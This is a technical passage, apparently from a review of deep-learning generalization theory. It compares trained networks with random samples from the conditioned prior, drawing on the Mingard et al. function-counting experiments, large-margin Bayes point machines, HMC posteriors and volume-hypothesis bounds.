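The result supports the signal-to-noise explanation but doesn't show that trained networks follow the conditioned prior, because the distribution of wide trained networks also has a mean proportional to the target margin and a variance independent of the margin. In the two-input example, a trained network gives x' the label of x with probability 0.72 at a margin of 1 and 0.96 at a margin of 3. Averaging nine trained networks at a margin of 1 also gives 0.96. Averaging m networks therefore has the same effect on label probabilities as multiplying the margin by √m, for both κ and Θ.

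Large margins remove the randomness within each distribution but not the difference between them. At an input 120 degrees from x, the conditioned prior has mean 0.109γ and the trained networks have mean −0.029γ. With a margin of 100, practically all sampled networks would output + there, and 99.8% of trained networks would output −. This assumes the trained networks are wide enough for Θ to stay constant, which requires more width as the margin grows.

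The same effect makes large margins risky for deep ensembles used to estimate uncertainty. The members' outputs vary as much as before, but their mean is so large that they all predict the same class. At an input 120 degrees from x, they would agree almost unanimously, although a single example at x carries very little information about that input. Farhang and colleagues suggest training each member to a small margin so that the members can still disagree.

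In the experiments on finite networks, a larger target raises the signal-to-noise ratio but also moves the weights further from their starting values, so the network may leave the kernel regime and learn features. Better features could account for part of the gain in accuracy, whereas the Gaussian-process model attributes all of it to reduced noise.

### One network in place of a majority vote

In *Kernel Interpolation as a Bayes Point Machine*, Bernstein, Farhang and Yue (2021) had earlier connected large margins to a different kind of average, the majority vote over a distribution of classifiers. Guess and Check instead predicts a label with a single random draw from such a distribution. The vote is usually more accurate, but it requires many classifiers. A Bayes point machine is a single classifier that approximates the vote.

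The usual method is to average the functions' outputs and take the sign of the average, but this doesn't always reproduce the majority vote. If three functions output 5, −1 and −1, the average is 1, but only one of the three (33%) predicts +. The disagreement can't be this large for a Gaussian process conditioned on correct training labels. A theorem from social choice theory, first used to study how many voters can disagree with the average voter, guarantees that at least 1/e of the draws, or about 37%, agree with the sign of the average.

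The average of the conditioned process is

κ(x,X) κ(X,X)⁻¹ E[f(X) | correct signs].

This is a kernel interpolator, the smoothest function, as measured by κ, that passes through given values. Here the values are the average training outputs among draws with the correct signs. They are hard to compute when there are many examples, and they generally differ in size. An isolated training input has an average output of 0.80, but the average falls to 0.53 if another training input 60 degrees away has the opposite label.

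To avoid this calculation, Bernstein and colleagues replaced the correlated training outputs with independent ones of equal variance. The average outputs then all have the same size, so the classifier is the sign of κ(x,X)κ(X,X)⁻¹Y, which interpolates the ±1 labels. A very wide network drawn from the prior and conditioned on an extremely large normalized margin approaches the same function, so its predictions approximately match the majority vote of small-margin draws. The thesis credits the basic observation about kernel interpolators to Seeger's 2002 work and presents the extension to neural networks as new.

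Bernstein and colleagues tested the idea by classifying digits as even or odd. For the Gaussian process, they compared the interpolator with 100,000 posterior draws that used the simplified distribution of training outputs. The interpolator had almost exactly the same test error as the majority vote of the draws, and both did much better than a single draw. They then trained 501 seven-layer networks of width 1,000 to small margins and one network to a target of 100 times the labels. The single network's test error closely matched that of the 501 networks' majority vote. The 2022 thesis describes the match more cautiously as "similar (though not identical)".

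If this argument is right, a network trained to a large margin should generalize better than a typical network found by Guess and Check, even if both depend on the same prior. *On the Implicit Biases of Architecture & Gradient Descent* found this pattern. Draws from the NNGP posterior did better than chance, and choosing a function with a much larger margin than is typical of the posterior substantially improved test performance. Part of the benefit of gradient descent may therefore come from selecting an unusual function from the posterior that behaves like an average of the others.

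The 501 voting networks came from gradient-based training, so the experiment doesn't compare a trained network with a vote among sampled ones. The large-margin network had about the same error as the interpolator with kernel κ, which provides an indirect link to sampling. But two classifiers with the same error can still make different predictions on individual digits.

The theory also doesn't prove that the average is better than a single draw. Whenever the average makes a mistake, at least 1/e of the draws make the same mistake, so its error is at most e ≈ 2.7 times the average error of the draws. For a majority vote, the corresponding factor is 2. Bernstein and colleagues combined the first result with a bound for single draws from the conditioned prior. With probability at least 1 − δ over training sets of N examples, the average error of a draw is at most

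1 − exp(−[ln(1/p) + ln(2N/δ)] / (N − 1)),

where p is the probability that a random function fits the training labels, the same p that determines the cost of Guess and Check. For N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and p = 2⁻²⁰⁰, the bound is 14% for a single draw and 38% for the average. With the coin-flip value p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound for a single draw rises to 51%.

The bounds therefore rank the interpolator below a single draw, although it was clearly better in the experiments. In the digit experiment, the bound for the interpolator was also too large to be informative, but it was about ten times smaller than an older bound for kernel classifiers. A different inequality, the C-bound, can show that voting helps when individual draws make many errors but on different inputs. If each draw is wrong 40% of the time and the square of the average vote, counted as ±1, has a mean of 0.05 across inputs, the majority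 is wrong at most 20% of the time. To apply this result to the interpolator, one has to add the fraction of inputs on which it disagrees with the vote, but Bernstein and colleagues measured how well the interpolator approximates the vote only through test error.

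## How often training and random sampling find the same function

Training and random sampling can reach the same test accuracy with different functions, so Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) compared the functions individually in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*. They trained up to a million networks on the same data, counted how often each function appeared, and compared the counts with the functions' probabilities under the prior conditioned on that data. The match wasn't exact, but it was close enough for them to name the prior, not SGD, as the main reason networks generalize.

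### Functions as strings of labels

Two networks almost never produce the same real-valued outputs, so comparing them requires a coarser definition of a function. Mingard and colleagues fixed a training set S and a test set E, both with two classes, and counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same label to every example in E. With 100 test images, a function is a string of 100 bits. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ such strings, and a large enough network can produce any of them while fitting S perfectly.

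P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that a network trained on S from a random start ends at the function f. P_B(f|S) is the probability of f under the conditioned prior. For a function that fits S,

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(f) is the probability that a random network gives the labels of f on both S and E, and P(S) is the probability that it fits S.

To estimate P_SGD, the researchers drew starting weights from a truncated Gaussian and trained until an epoch (one pass through the training set) ended with no training errors. They then recorded the network's labels on E and repeated this 10,000 to 1,000,000 times. The estimate is the share of runs that ended at f. Doubling the size of E roughly squares the number of runs needed, so the test sets had at most 100 examples.

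Guess and Check is hopeless with 10,000 training images, so the estimate of P_B relies on the Gaussian process with kernel κ. The researchers used a different method for each loss:

- For squared error, they conditioned the process on targets of ±1, drew outputs for the test images, kept only the signs, and counted how often each string appeared.
- For cross-entropy, they conditioned on the labels themselves. This has no exact formula, so they estimated P(f) and P(S) by expectation propagation, a method that approximates the effect of each label by a Gaussian factor, and divided one by the other.

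Expectation propagation can estimate probabilities far too small to sample, but its errors are hard to check.

### What a million runs found

In the main experiment, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned to classify digits as even or odd from 10,000 images. A million SGD runs and a million draws from the Gaussian process had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the runs and 99.96% of the draws. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of each distribution. According to Mingard's 2025 thesis, a single function with one error accounted for about half of each distribution.

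The two estimates for a given function usually agreed within a factor of ten. The average probability of a function that fits the training set is about 10⁻³⁰, so both procedures concentrate on the same tiny fraction of these functions.

Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison with other data, networks and optimizers (variants of SGD that adapt the size of each step):

| Task | Network | Training / test examples | Optimizer and loss | Average test error after training |
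|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd digits | Fully connected | 10,000 / 100 | SGD, squared error | 1.88% |
| Even or odd digits | Fully connected | 10,000 / 100 | Adagrad, squared error, 64 error-free epochs | 1.53% |
| Even or odd digits | Fully connected | 10,000 / 100 | Adagrad, cross-entropy, 64 error-free epochs | 2.63% |
| Two groups of clothing | Fully connected | 10,000 / 100 | Adam, cross-entropy | 2.11% |
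| Two groups of clothing | Convolutional | 10,000 / 100 | Adam, cross-entropy | 2.25% |
| Two groups of clothing | Convolutional with max-pooling | 10,000 / 100 | Adam, cross-entropy | 1.96% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | LSTM, a network for sequences | 45,000 / 50 | Adam, cross-entropy | 4.28% |
| Radar signals from the ionosphere | Fully connected | 301 / 50 | Adam, squared error | 4.59% |

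The probabilities of functions under training and conditioning were correlated in every case, though less tightly for the film reviews and radar signals. The two probabilities differed more with cross-entropy than with squared error, which the researchers think may be due to expectation propagation. Increasing the number of training digits from 1,000 to 20,000 made the correlation much tighter.

The max-pooling result is useful because it comes from deliberately changing the prior. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch of a layer's output. Adding it to the convolutional network raised the probability of the most accurate function found, both under the Gaussian process and after training.

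The tangent kernel did worse at predicting SGD, although it describes gradient descent on very wide networks. The average errors were close, at 1.69% for the tangent kernel, 1.61% for the conditioned prior and 1.88% for SGD. But ten million draws from the tangent kernel's distribution missed functions that SGD found in 34% of its runs. Mingard's thesis mentions two low-error functions that SGD found about 5% of the time and the tangent kernel found at most about once in 100,000 draws.

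Mingard and colleagues suspected that κ matched better than the tangent kernel because the theory assumes an infinitesimal learning rate. The stopping rule may also matter, because the runs stopped as soon as all the training labels were correct, whereas the usual formula describes a network whose outputs exactly equal their targets. If these networks had been in the kernel regime and had trained to convergence, the tangent kernel should have given the better prediction, so the closer match with κ isn't evidence that both conditions held.

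### Optimizer, batch size and loss

P_B doesn't depend on the batch size or the optimizer, so any effect these have on the trained networks is a departure from it. When the fully connected network was trained on the digits with Adam and cross-entropy, the average error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.20% with 128 and 2.67% with 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at batch size 512 lowered the error to 2.14%, and the most common functions then had nearly the same frequencies as at batch size 128. With squared error, networks trained with larger batches generalized better instead.

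The distribution of functions found by training also depended on the optimizer. Adam and Adagrad produced very similar distributions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. Adam with a batch size of 32 behaved much like RMSprop with a batch size of 128.

Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects. They separate the question of why networks with far more weights than examples generalize at all from the question of how tuning improves a network that already generalizes. A function picked uniformly from those that fit the training set would misclassify about half the test images, while every variant above misclassified fewer than 3%. Calling the effects second-order is therefore reasonable for the first question. But the change in batch size more than doubled the number of errors, and the conditioned prior does not predict this increase.

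### Agreement within a factor of ten

Agreement over many orders of magnitude sounds stricter than it is. Suppose that only ten of the 100 test images are hard, that sampled networks get each of them wrong with probability 0.1 and trained networks with probability 0.2, and that errors on different images are independent. Each function's probability is then a product of ten factors:

| Errors made by the function | Probability under sampling | Probability under training | Ratio of larger to smaller |
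|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.349 | 0.107 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.027 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.0043 | 0.0067 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.00048 | 0.0017 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.000053 | 0.00042 | 7.9 |

The trained networks make twice as many errors as the randomly sampled ones, even though the two sets of probabilities would look very well correlated on a logarithmic plot. For each of the 386 functions with up to four errors, the probabilities under training and random sampling agree within a factor of ten. Together, these functions hold more than 96% of each distribution.

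The independence assumption comes from the experiment itself, in which Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were approximately independent and that the probability of misclassification varied a lot between images. The 913 shared functions therefore provide far fewer than 913 separate confirmations. If ten images are hard, their ten misclassification probabilities determine the probabilities of all 1,024 functions that differ only on those images. The correlation mostly shows that networks found by training and by sampling tend to misclassify the same images.

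In the digit experiment, trained networks made 17% more errors than draws from the Gaussian process, a gap far too large to be chance with a million samples of each. About 23,000 SGD runs ended at functions that never appeared among the draws, while only about 400 draws gave functions that SGD never found. The strictest claim, that any given function has the same probability under both procedures, is therefore false here, as Mingard's thesis acknowledges.

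The experiment also can't measure the probabilities of functions that turn up less than about once in a million runs, which are nearly all of the 10³⁰ possible functions. Expectation propagation suggests that P_B falls roughly exponentially as the number of test errors rises. This fall is necessary for good generalization, because more than half of all possible functions make between 47 and 53 errors, and only about one in 10²⁵ makes three or fewer. Mingard and colleagues say they can only conjecture that P_SGD also falls exponentially.

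One explanation for the correlation compares two regions of weight space. The volume of the set of weights that compute a function f determines P_B, the probability of finding f by random sampling. The set of starting weights from which training ends at f determines P_SGD, the probability of finding f by training. If the volumes for different functions differ by many orders of magnitude, training probably reaches a function with a huge volume from many starting points. This heuristic argument predicts that the correlation should weaken when the volumes are more similar.

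Randomizing 20% of the training labels made P_B less biased towards low-error functions and weakened the correlation between P_B and P_SGD. On 50 test images, the average error was 13.4% for trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the probability under P_B but only 24.3% under P_SGD. Part of this gap may come from the Gaussian process's noise term, which lets it fit wrong labels only approximately, while every SGD run had to reproduce all of them. The trained networks did worse than the conditioned prior here, so the result doesn't suggest that SGD adds a helpful bias of its own.

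### What the Gaussian process measures

The squared-error estimate, which avoids expectation propagation, differs slightly from P_B because it conditions the prior on outputs near ±1, whereas Guess and Check requires only correct signs. In the two-input example, a positive output at x' is 71% likely given a positive output at x, but 78% likely given an output of exactly 1 there. The estimate therefore also depends on the scale of the random weights, which has no effect on Guess and Check in a ReLU network without biases.

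Recording only labels also hides differences in the outputs. In the same example, the average outputs of 0.609 under conditioning and 0.471 after training both count as a +. On an easy task, most outputs are far enough from zero that such differences don't change the sign. Training and random sampling could therefore agree on labels but differ in confidence or margins for the same networks.

A more basic objection is that a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel can't learn features, while trained networks can. In an online discussion of the work, one of its authors replied that SGD finds functions in proportion to their volume near the initialization, and that the Gaussian process is only a tool for measuring that volume, not a model of the trained network.

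For wide networks, this reply works only if "near" means the whole region from which the starting weights come. Suppose instead that we take one starting network and add an independent Gaussian perturbation with a small standard deviation s to every weight. To first order, the change in the output has covariance s²Θ. If we keep only the perturbed networks that output y at x, their average output at x' is

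f_start(x') + [Θ(x',x)/Θ(x,x)] (y − f_start(x)).

This is the function that gradient descent reaches. Averaged over starting networks, it gives 0.471y, whereas the conditioned prior gives 0.609y. In the kernel regime, the volume close to a particular starting point therefore predicts the result of gradient descent, but that volume is measured using the kernel Θ. The kernel κ applies only when the perturbations are large enough to erase the starting weights. The experiments used κ, so they measured volume under the entire initialization distribution.

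The author also said the broader claim would remain a conjecture until someone found a rigorous way to compare sampled and trained networks of finite width. Another researcher in the discussion thought the tasks were not quite large enough to justify confidence.

### Sampling the posterior of a real network

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) provides a test that doesn't depend on the infinite-width limit. It uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the weights as the position of a particle moving over a landscape shaped by the posterior density. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows its path using gradients from the full training set, and accepts or rejects the end point. With enough steps, the samples follow the exact posterior at any width.

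The network was a 20-layer residual network with SiLU activations, trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 photographs in ten classes. Each sample took 70,248 gradient steps. The researchers ran three independent chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. The sampling took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training, spread over hundreds of specialized processors.

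They averaged the predicted class probabilities over the samples and compared the result with methods that need less computation. Agreement is the share of test images on which two methods rank the same class first. Total variation distance measures how much the two methods' class probabilities differ on each image, averaged over all images. They also compared the methods on a test set of artificially corrupted photographs.

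| Compared with HMC | Agreement | Total variation | Agreement, corrupted images | Total variation, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Best method with noise added during training | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Single network trained with SGD | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

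The deep ensemble is a fairer comparison than the single network, because HMC also averages over many functions. The ensemble's predictions differed from HMC's on 8.5% of the ordinary images, while two sets of HMC samples differed from each other on 6.0%. The ensemble was also closer to HMC than a standard variational approximation of the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles approximate the Bayesian average reasonably well but make distinct predictions.

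HMC was slightly more accurate than the ensemble on ordinary images (89.6% against 88.5%) but much less accurate on corrupted ones (70.9% against 77.0%). A test set drawn from the same source as the training data, like those in the function-counting experiments, can therefore hide a large difference in how the two methods generalize.

It is uncertain how well the chains represent the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues found no sign of poor mixing in the predictions as a whole, since a standard convergence measure was satisfactory for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, but some weights clearly hadn't mixed. The distance of 0.074 between chains is also suspiciously large. If 240 and 480 independent draws split evenly between two labels for an image, chance would produce an average distance of only about 0.03, and less for most images, which are less ambiguous. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues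 (2022) argue in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* that even the best inference methods, with impractical amounts of computation, don't represent such posteriors faithfully.

The posterior also differed in two ways from an ordinary initialization's prior conditioned on fitting the training labels. Every weight had the same prior variance of 1/5, whereas standard initialization uses smaller variances in wider layers, and the likelihood favored correct training labels without requiring them. The gap between HMC and the ensemble may therefore come partly from the different prior, partly from chains that hadn't converged, and partly from gradient descent. The experiment also compares averages, so it can't show how often either method finds a particular function.

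### Harder images and noisier priors

In his thesis, Mingard returned to the 2021 comparison with harder cases and found that the answer depends on the network. These later experiments were unpublished when he submitted the thesis in October 2025. He summarizes the earlier results as

log P_OPT(f|S) ≈ a log P_B(f|S),

up to a constant, where P_OPT is the counterpart of P_SGD for any optimizer and a is usually at least 1. With a = 1.2, a function that is ten times as probable as another under conditioning would be 16 times as probable after training. An optimizer with a > 1 therefore exaggerates the preferences of the prior. The SGD experiment on digits seems to lean the other way, since SGD found rare functions more often than the Gaussian process did.

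The relation did not hold for a small convolutional network with pooling on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. The trained networks and the matching Gaussian process differed by only 1.4 percentage points in average performance, but they tended to classify different images correctly. The Gaussian process misclassified each of two images about 75% of the time, and the trained networks about 5%. The difference on either image alone implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.7 between the two distributions, where the maximum is 1.

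Mingard attributes this to learned features that the prior doesn't capture. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because it compares finite trained networks with a Gaussian process, which describes infinitely wide random networks. Randomly sampled networks of the same finite size might also have differed from the Gaussian process on these images.

He also tested five-layer tanh networks on digits, with larger initial weights that make random functions more chaotic. At the standard scale, trained networks and Gaussian-process draws both had errors below 0.3%. With weights five times as large, draws averaged 41.0% error and trained networks 9.8%. No function appeared twice in 100,000 samples at this scale, so he compared how often each method misclassified each image. The majority votes of the two methods differed on only one image.

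As in the large-margin experiments, a trained network here behaves more like an average of many posterior draws than like a single draw. Mingard argues that training reduces the random variation from initialization, and that better generalization therefore doesn't always require new features. The kernel-regime formulas for squared loss don't predict this reduction, so it must come from something they leave out, such as Adam, the stopping rule or a kernel that changes during training.

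## Whether randomly sampled fits generalize as well as trained ones

Mingard and colleagues had to use a Gaussian process in place of networks found by Guess and Check. A more direct test is to sample some networks, train others on the same data, and compare the two groups' average test accuracy. A clear difference would show that gradient descent adds something the prior lacks.

### What the volume hypothesis claims

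The volume hypothesis claims that most of the volume that fits the training data also generalizes well. If this is true, an optimizer needs no bias of its own, because almost any way of reaching a fit leads to one that generalizes well. Pakman and colleagues distinguish this claim from other recent work on "volume", which measures the size of regions with low training error, regardless of their test error.

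They also object that the hypothesis explains little by itself. Whether a fit generalizes depends on the true labels outside the training set, which neither the network nor the training data determines. In the two-weight perceptron, three quarters of the weight settings that label the training example (1,0) as + also label (1,1) as +. Most of the settings that fit the example therefore generalize if the true label of (1,1) is + and fail to if it is −, although the network, the training example and the volumes are the same in both cases.

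Pakman and colleagues treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. In their account, simple functions take up most of the volume, so sampling generalizes well when the target is simple. This is a better explanation, but it also assumes that real tasks have targets the architecture can express compactly. The hypothesis is still testable, because researchers can measure how much of the volume generalizes for any particular task.

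### Searching through a list of functions

The prior guarantees good generalization if the target function is probable enough. Let p₀ be the probability that a random network computes the target, meaning that it labels practically every input correctly. Guess and Check is equivalent to writing down an endless list of random networks before seeing the training data, then taking the first one that fits. Any network that computes the target fits the data, so the search never goes past the first such network, which on average is number 1/p₀ on the list. Guess and Check therefore acts like a search over about 1/p₀ functions chosen in advance.

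A function with a true error rate of at least ε fits N independent training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is less than e^(−εN). The probability that at least one of 1/p₀ such functions fits is therefore below e^(−εN)/p₀. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

N = [ln(1/p₀) + ln(1/δ)] / ε

examples. With p₀ = 2⁻⁵⁰, an error of 5% and a confidence of 95%, this gives about 750.

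The calculation isn't quite a proof, because the target may come later on the list than number 1/p₀. But with probability at least 97.5%, it is among the first ln(40)/p₀ networks. Repeating the calculation for this longer list, and allowing a 2.5% chance that a bad function on it fits, raises the requirement to about 790 examples. Buzaglo and colleagues prove the guarantee with a simpler formula,

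N > [ln(1/p₀) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε,

which asks for about 915.

The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of 1/p₀, while the number of draws can grow in proportion to 1/p₀. Halving p₀ adds about 14 examples but doubles the upper bound on the expected number of draws, which is already 10¹⁵ for p₀ = 2⁻⁵⁰. A sampler that generalizes well from a modest dataset can therefore need too many draws to be feasible.

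Buzaglo and colleagues also show that the share of bad fits shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows. If the target has prior probability p₀ = 2⁻⁵⁰ and there are 2,000 examples, fits with an error of 5% or more almost certainly make up less than 0.004% of the volume of all fits. This proves the volume hypothesis, provided the target has this much prior probability.

Sampling may still generalize well when p₀ is tiny, because p₀ includes only networks that compute the target exactly. Functions that are right on 99% of inputs may have far more volume in total. The bound also doesn't apply to gradient descent, which could do better or worse on the same data.

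### Narrow teachers

Applying the bound requires an estimate of p₀. Buzaglo and colleagues get one by extending the counting argument for the 100-unit network to networks of any depth. They assume that a narrow "teacher" network computes the target, and they sample a "student" with the same number of layers but more units in each. Every weight and bias takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. The activation function must map zero to zero, as the ReLU does.

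The student computes the target if some of its units copy the teacher's weights and biases and ignore all the surplus units in the layer before. Let tₗ and dₗ be the widths of layer l in the teacher and student, with d₀ inputs. Each of the tₗ copied units needs the right value for all dₗ₋₁ incoming weights and one bias, so

ln(1/p₀) ≤ ln Q · Σ tₗ (dₗ₋₁ + 1).

The theorem gives a better bound for networks in which a trainable scale multiplies each unit's weighted sum, as in batch normalization. Setting the scale and bias of a surplus unit to zero switches it off, whatever its other weights are. The sum in the bound then becomes Σ (tₗtₗ₋₁ + 2dₗ), where t₀ = d₀.

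As an example, take 100 inputs, two hidden layers and one output. The student has 1,000 units in each hidden layer, the teacher has 10, and weights take four values. The table gives the number of examples that guarantees an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence:

| Basis of the guarantee | Values that count | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| All the student's weights and biases | 1,103,001 | 31 million |
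| Teacher, ordinary student | 12,021 | 334,000 |
| Teacher, student with scaled units | 5,112 | 142,000 |
| Searching only networks of the teacher's size | 1,131 | 31,000 |

The sampler isn't given the teacher's width, yet it needs only about 1% as many examples as would be expected from the student's size. When the student is much wider than the teacher, only the bound for networks with scaled units comes close to the teacher's complexity. Both bounds get worse as the student gets wider. Doubling the width of its hidden layers raises the number of examples required by over 90% without scales and by almost 80% with them. The theorem therefore limits the harm from extra width but doesn't predict any benefit.

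It is unknown whether real tasks have such narrow teachers. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how narrow a teacher would have to be for their bound to match the test error of ResNet-50, a standard image network, which is about 25% on the ImageNet photographs. The teacher would have to label every photograph correctly with 5% as many channels per layer as ResNet-50, or about 159,000 parameters. They point out that no network has reached zero test error even on handwritten digits, and that training might not find the narrow teacher even if it exists.

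### Continuous weights and wrong labels

The counting argument fails for continuous weights, because a continuous random weight has zero probability of being exactly zero. Buzaglo and colleagues derive a bound for networks with one hidden layer by assuming that the training inputs keep a minimum angle from the boundaries where the teacher's units switch on or off. But on Gaussian data, the angles they measured were so small that this bound was no better than the one for quantized weights.

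Madhow and Wang prove a version for deep ReLU networks. They let each copied weight vary within a small interval around the teacher's value, and switch surplus units off with strongly negative biases. These units output exactly zero, so their outgoing weights can take any values. For a teacher of width w and depth d and a student of width W and depth D, the error rate is at most of order wdWD/N, up to logarithmic factors, where an output counts as an error if it differs from the truth by more than the tolerance τ. One factor of d arises because the weights are continuous and small deviations from the teacher's values can grow from layer to layer.

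The theorem also allows m of the N training labels to be wrong. A sampled network has to reproduce the wrong labels, but it need not be wrong elsewhere. The proof adds narrow spikes to the teacher that fit only the corrupted points, then counts the students that compute nearly the same function. The bound becomes W(wD + m)d/N. If a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, the bound no longer approaches zero as the dataset grows. With 1% wrong labels and a width of W = 100, Wm/N alone equals 1, so the bound is uninformative at realistic widths.

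### Experiments with up to 32 images

The first experimental evidence for the volume hypothesis was that networks trained with very different optimizers generalize. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports that an image classifier trained with 13 different methods always did far better than a linear model. One of the methods uses second derivatives, and another chooses its steps by solving least-squares problems. But methods like these all improve a network step by step, so they may share a bias. Guess and Check is a stricter test because it takes no steps.

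Chiang et al. compared SGD with Guess and Check and with Pattern Search, which changes the weights without computing gradients. With few training examples, both alternatives reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. In the abstract of their conference talk, Chiang et al. call the tendency to generalize "generic", meaning that it doesn't depend strongly on the optimizer. Fits that generalize badly do exist, though ordinary SGD doesn't reveal them. Chiang et al. produced them with a "poisoned" loss that made networks fit 11 training examples but fail on five test examples.

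Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with LeNet, a small convolutional network, and traced the agreement between SGD and Guess and Check to the starting weights. Chiang et al. had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. With 2,000 networks per method and 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and Guess and Check averaged 82.8%. When Peleg and Hein switched SGD to standard initializations, its accuracy rose to 96.3%, while Guess and Check's stayed about the same.

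Large starting weights produce large outputs. In a layer with 300 inputs, weights drawn from [−1, 1] have a standard deviation of 0.58, about seven times the usual value for ReLU networks, so three such layers make the outputs roughly 350 times larger than usual. Under cross-entropy loss, an example with a margin of 10 contributes 1/22,000 as much to the gradient as a badly misclassified one. Training therefore practically stops as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, even if the decision boundary lies very close to some of them. Peleg and Hein conclude that Chiang et al. had effectively compared sampling with SGD that stopped too early.

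Further SGD training improved the test accuracy of networks found by Guess and Check in almost every case, even though they already fit the training data. They then did no better or worse than networks trained from ordinary random starts. On this task, SGD therefore ends in a part of the fitting region that random sampling rarely reaches.

The gap of over 13 percentage points is too large to call sampled and trained networks equally good, but the prior still contributes a lot. A function picked uniformly among those that fit would have an expected error of 50%. Sampling from the prior removes about two thirds of those errors, and SGD removes most of the rest. Peleg and Hein averaged the accuracies of individual sampled networks, whereas a large-margin network behaves much like a majority vote of posterior draws. Part of SGD's advantage may therefore come from a smaller random component, not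 from a preference for different functions. Comparing SGD with a majority vote among the sampled networks would measure how much of the advantage this explains.

### Width, depth and the choice of normalization

Chiang et al. had also reported that wider sampled networks generalize better. They grouped networks by a normalized loss, computed after dividing each output by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, and compared networks within each group. Unlike the normalized margin of Farhang and colleagues, this measure doesn't correct for layer width. With standard random weights, doubling the width of two hidden layers doubles the product of the norms without changing the typical size of the outputs. The wide networks in a given group therefore have unusually large outputs.

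Peleg and Hein instead normalized by the steepest slope of the output with respect to the input, estimated on the training and test images. Within a fixed group, the accuracy of sampled networks then fell with width, the opposite of what Chiang et al. had found. Because this result depends on the normalization, Peleg and Hein based their conclusions on plain average accuracy.

The tests used a fully connected network, LeNet and a small residual network. One task was to distinguish images of the digits 0 and 7, with up to 32 training images, and the other was to distinguish photographs of birds and ships, with up to 24. The comparison used 100 networks that fit the data for each method and training-set size, and it was repeated with four different training sets.

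Greater width improved SGD on every task but left the accuracy of Guess and Check almost unchanged, apart from a slight gain for the narrowest LeNets on photographs. The probability that a random network fits the training set also stayed constant. The Gaussian-process limit predicts both results for sampling, because once a network is wide, adding units hardly changes its function-space prior and so can't change the conditioned prior much either. The improvement in SGD must come from something else, and Peleg and Hein found that wider trained networks had larger margins.

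Greater depth always lowered the accuracy of sampled networks, and it either lowered the accuracy of trained networks or left it unchanged. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training set. The kernel recursion suggests that this is because deeper networks produce simpler functions. Each extra layer makes a wide random ReLU network more likely to give different inputs the same label, so a training set with two classes becomes harder to fit by chance. On this reading, depth lowers accuracy because it strengthens the bias toward nearly constant functions, and a handful of images is too little data to overcome that bias. Peleg and Hein instead interpret the lower chance of fitting the training set as a sign that deeper networks produce more complex functions.

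### Width and depth in matrix factorization

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves what happens to Guess and Check as width or depth grows without limit, which experiments with a few dozen images can't show. The proofs are for matrix factorization, where the network is a product of weight matrices, with or without a nonlinear function between them. The task is to recover an unknown matrix from a few measurements, such as some of its entries. As width increases, the accuracy of Guess and Check falls to that of a random draw that ignores the data, but as depth increases, Guess and Check approaches perfect recovery.

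The Gaussian limit explains the effect of width. Suppose that a 2-by-2 matrix has rank one, which means that its rows are multiples of each other, and that three of its entries are known to be 1. The fourth must then also be 1. A student with two layers and width n computes the entries

M_ab = (1/√n) Σ u_ak v_kb,

where the sum runs over k = 1, …, n and all the weights are independent standard Gaussians. With n = 1, every such matrix has rank one, so any sample that fits the three known entries also gets the fourth right.

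As n grows, the four entries become jointly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The covariance of any two different entries is zero, because each term in it contains a mean-zero weight that appears only once. The entries are therefore independent in the limit, so knowing three of them doesn't help predict the fourth. For large n, the fourth entry of a sampled fit has a mean of about 1/n and a standard deviation of about 1. At width 100, its mean is about 0.01, while the correct value is 1.

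This argument proves the limit for the linear model, because when the prior converges, so does Guess and Check with a fixed tolerance. It also works for other linear measurements, because a Gaussian with independent entries of equal variance has no preferred direction. A measurement in one direction therefore gives no information about perpendicular directions.

The columns of the matrix are the outputs for perpendicular inputs, however, and whether these are independent depends on the model. An odd activation function such as tanh keeps them uncorrelated, but the ReLU doesn't. With one wide hidden layer of ReLU units, the outputs for two perpendicular inputs of length 1 have covariance 1/π, or about 0.32, so observing one helps to predict the other. The width theorem therefore doesn't imply that sampling fails for wide image classifiers, and Peleg and Hein found that the accuracy of their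 sampled networks hardly changed with width.

The paper describes its width theorem as the first canonical case in which Guess and Check is provably worse than gradient descent. This advantage can't come from the kernel regime, because with standard random weights the tangent kernel Θ between two different entries of the wide linear model also approaches zero. Training on three entries would then leave the fourth at its random starting value, which is no better than sampling. To do better, gradient descent has to leave this regime, for example by starting from very small weights. Madhow and Wang cite several results in which gradient-based training favors low-rank matrices.

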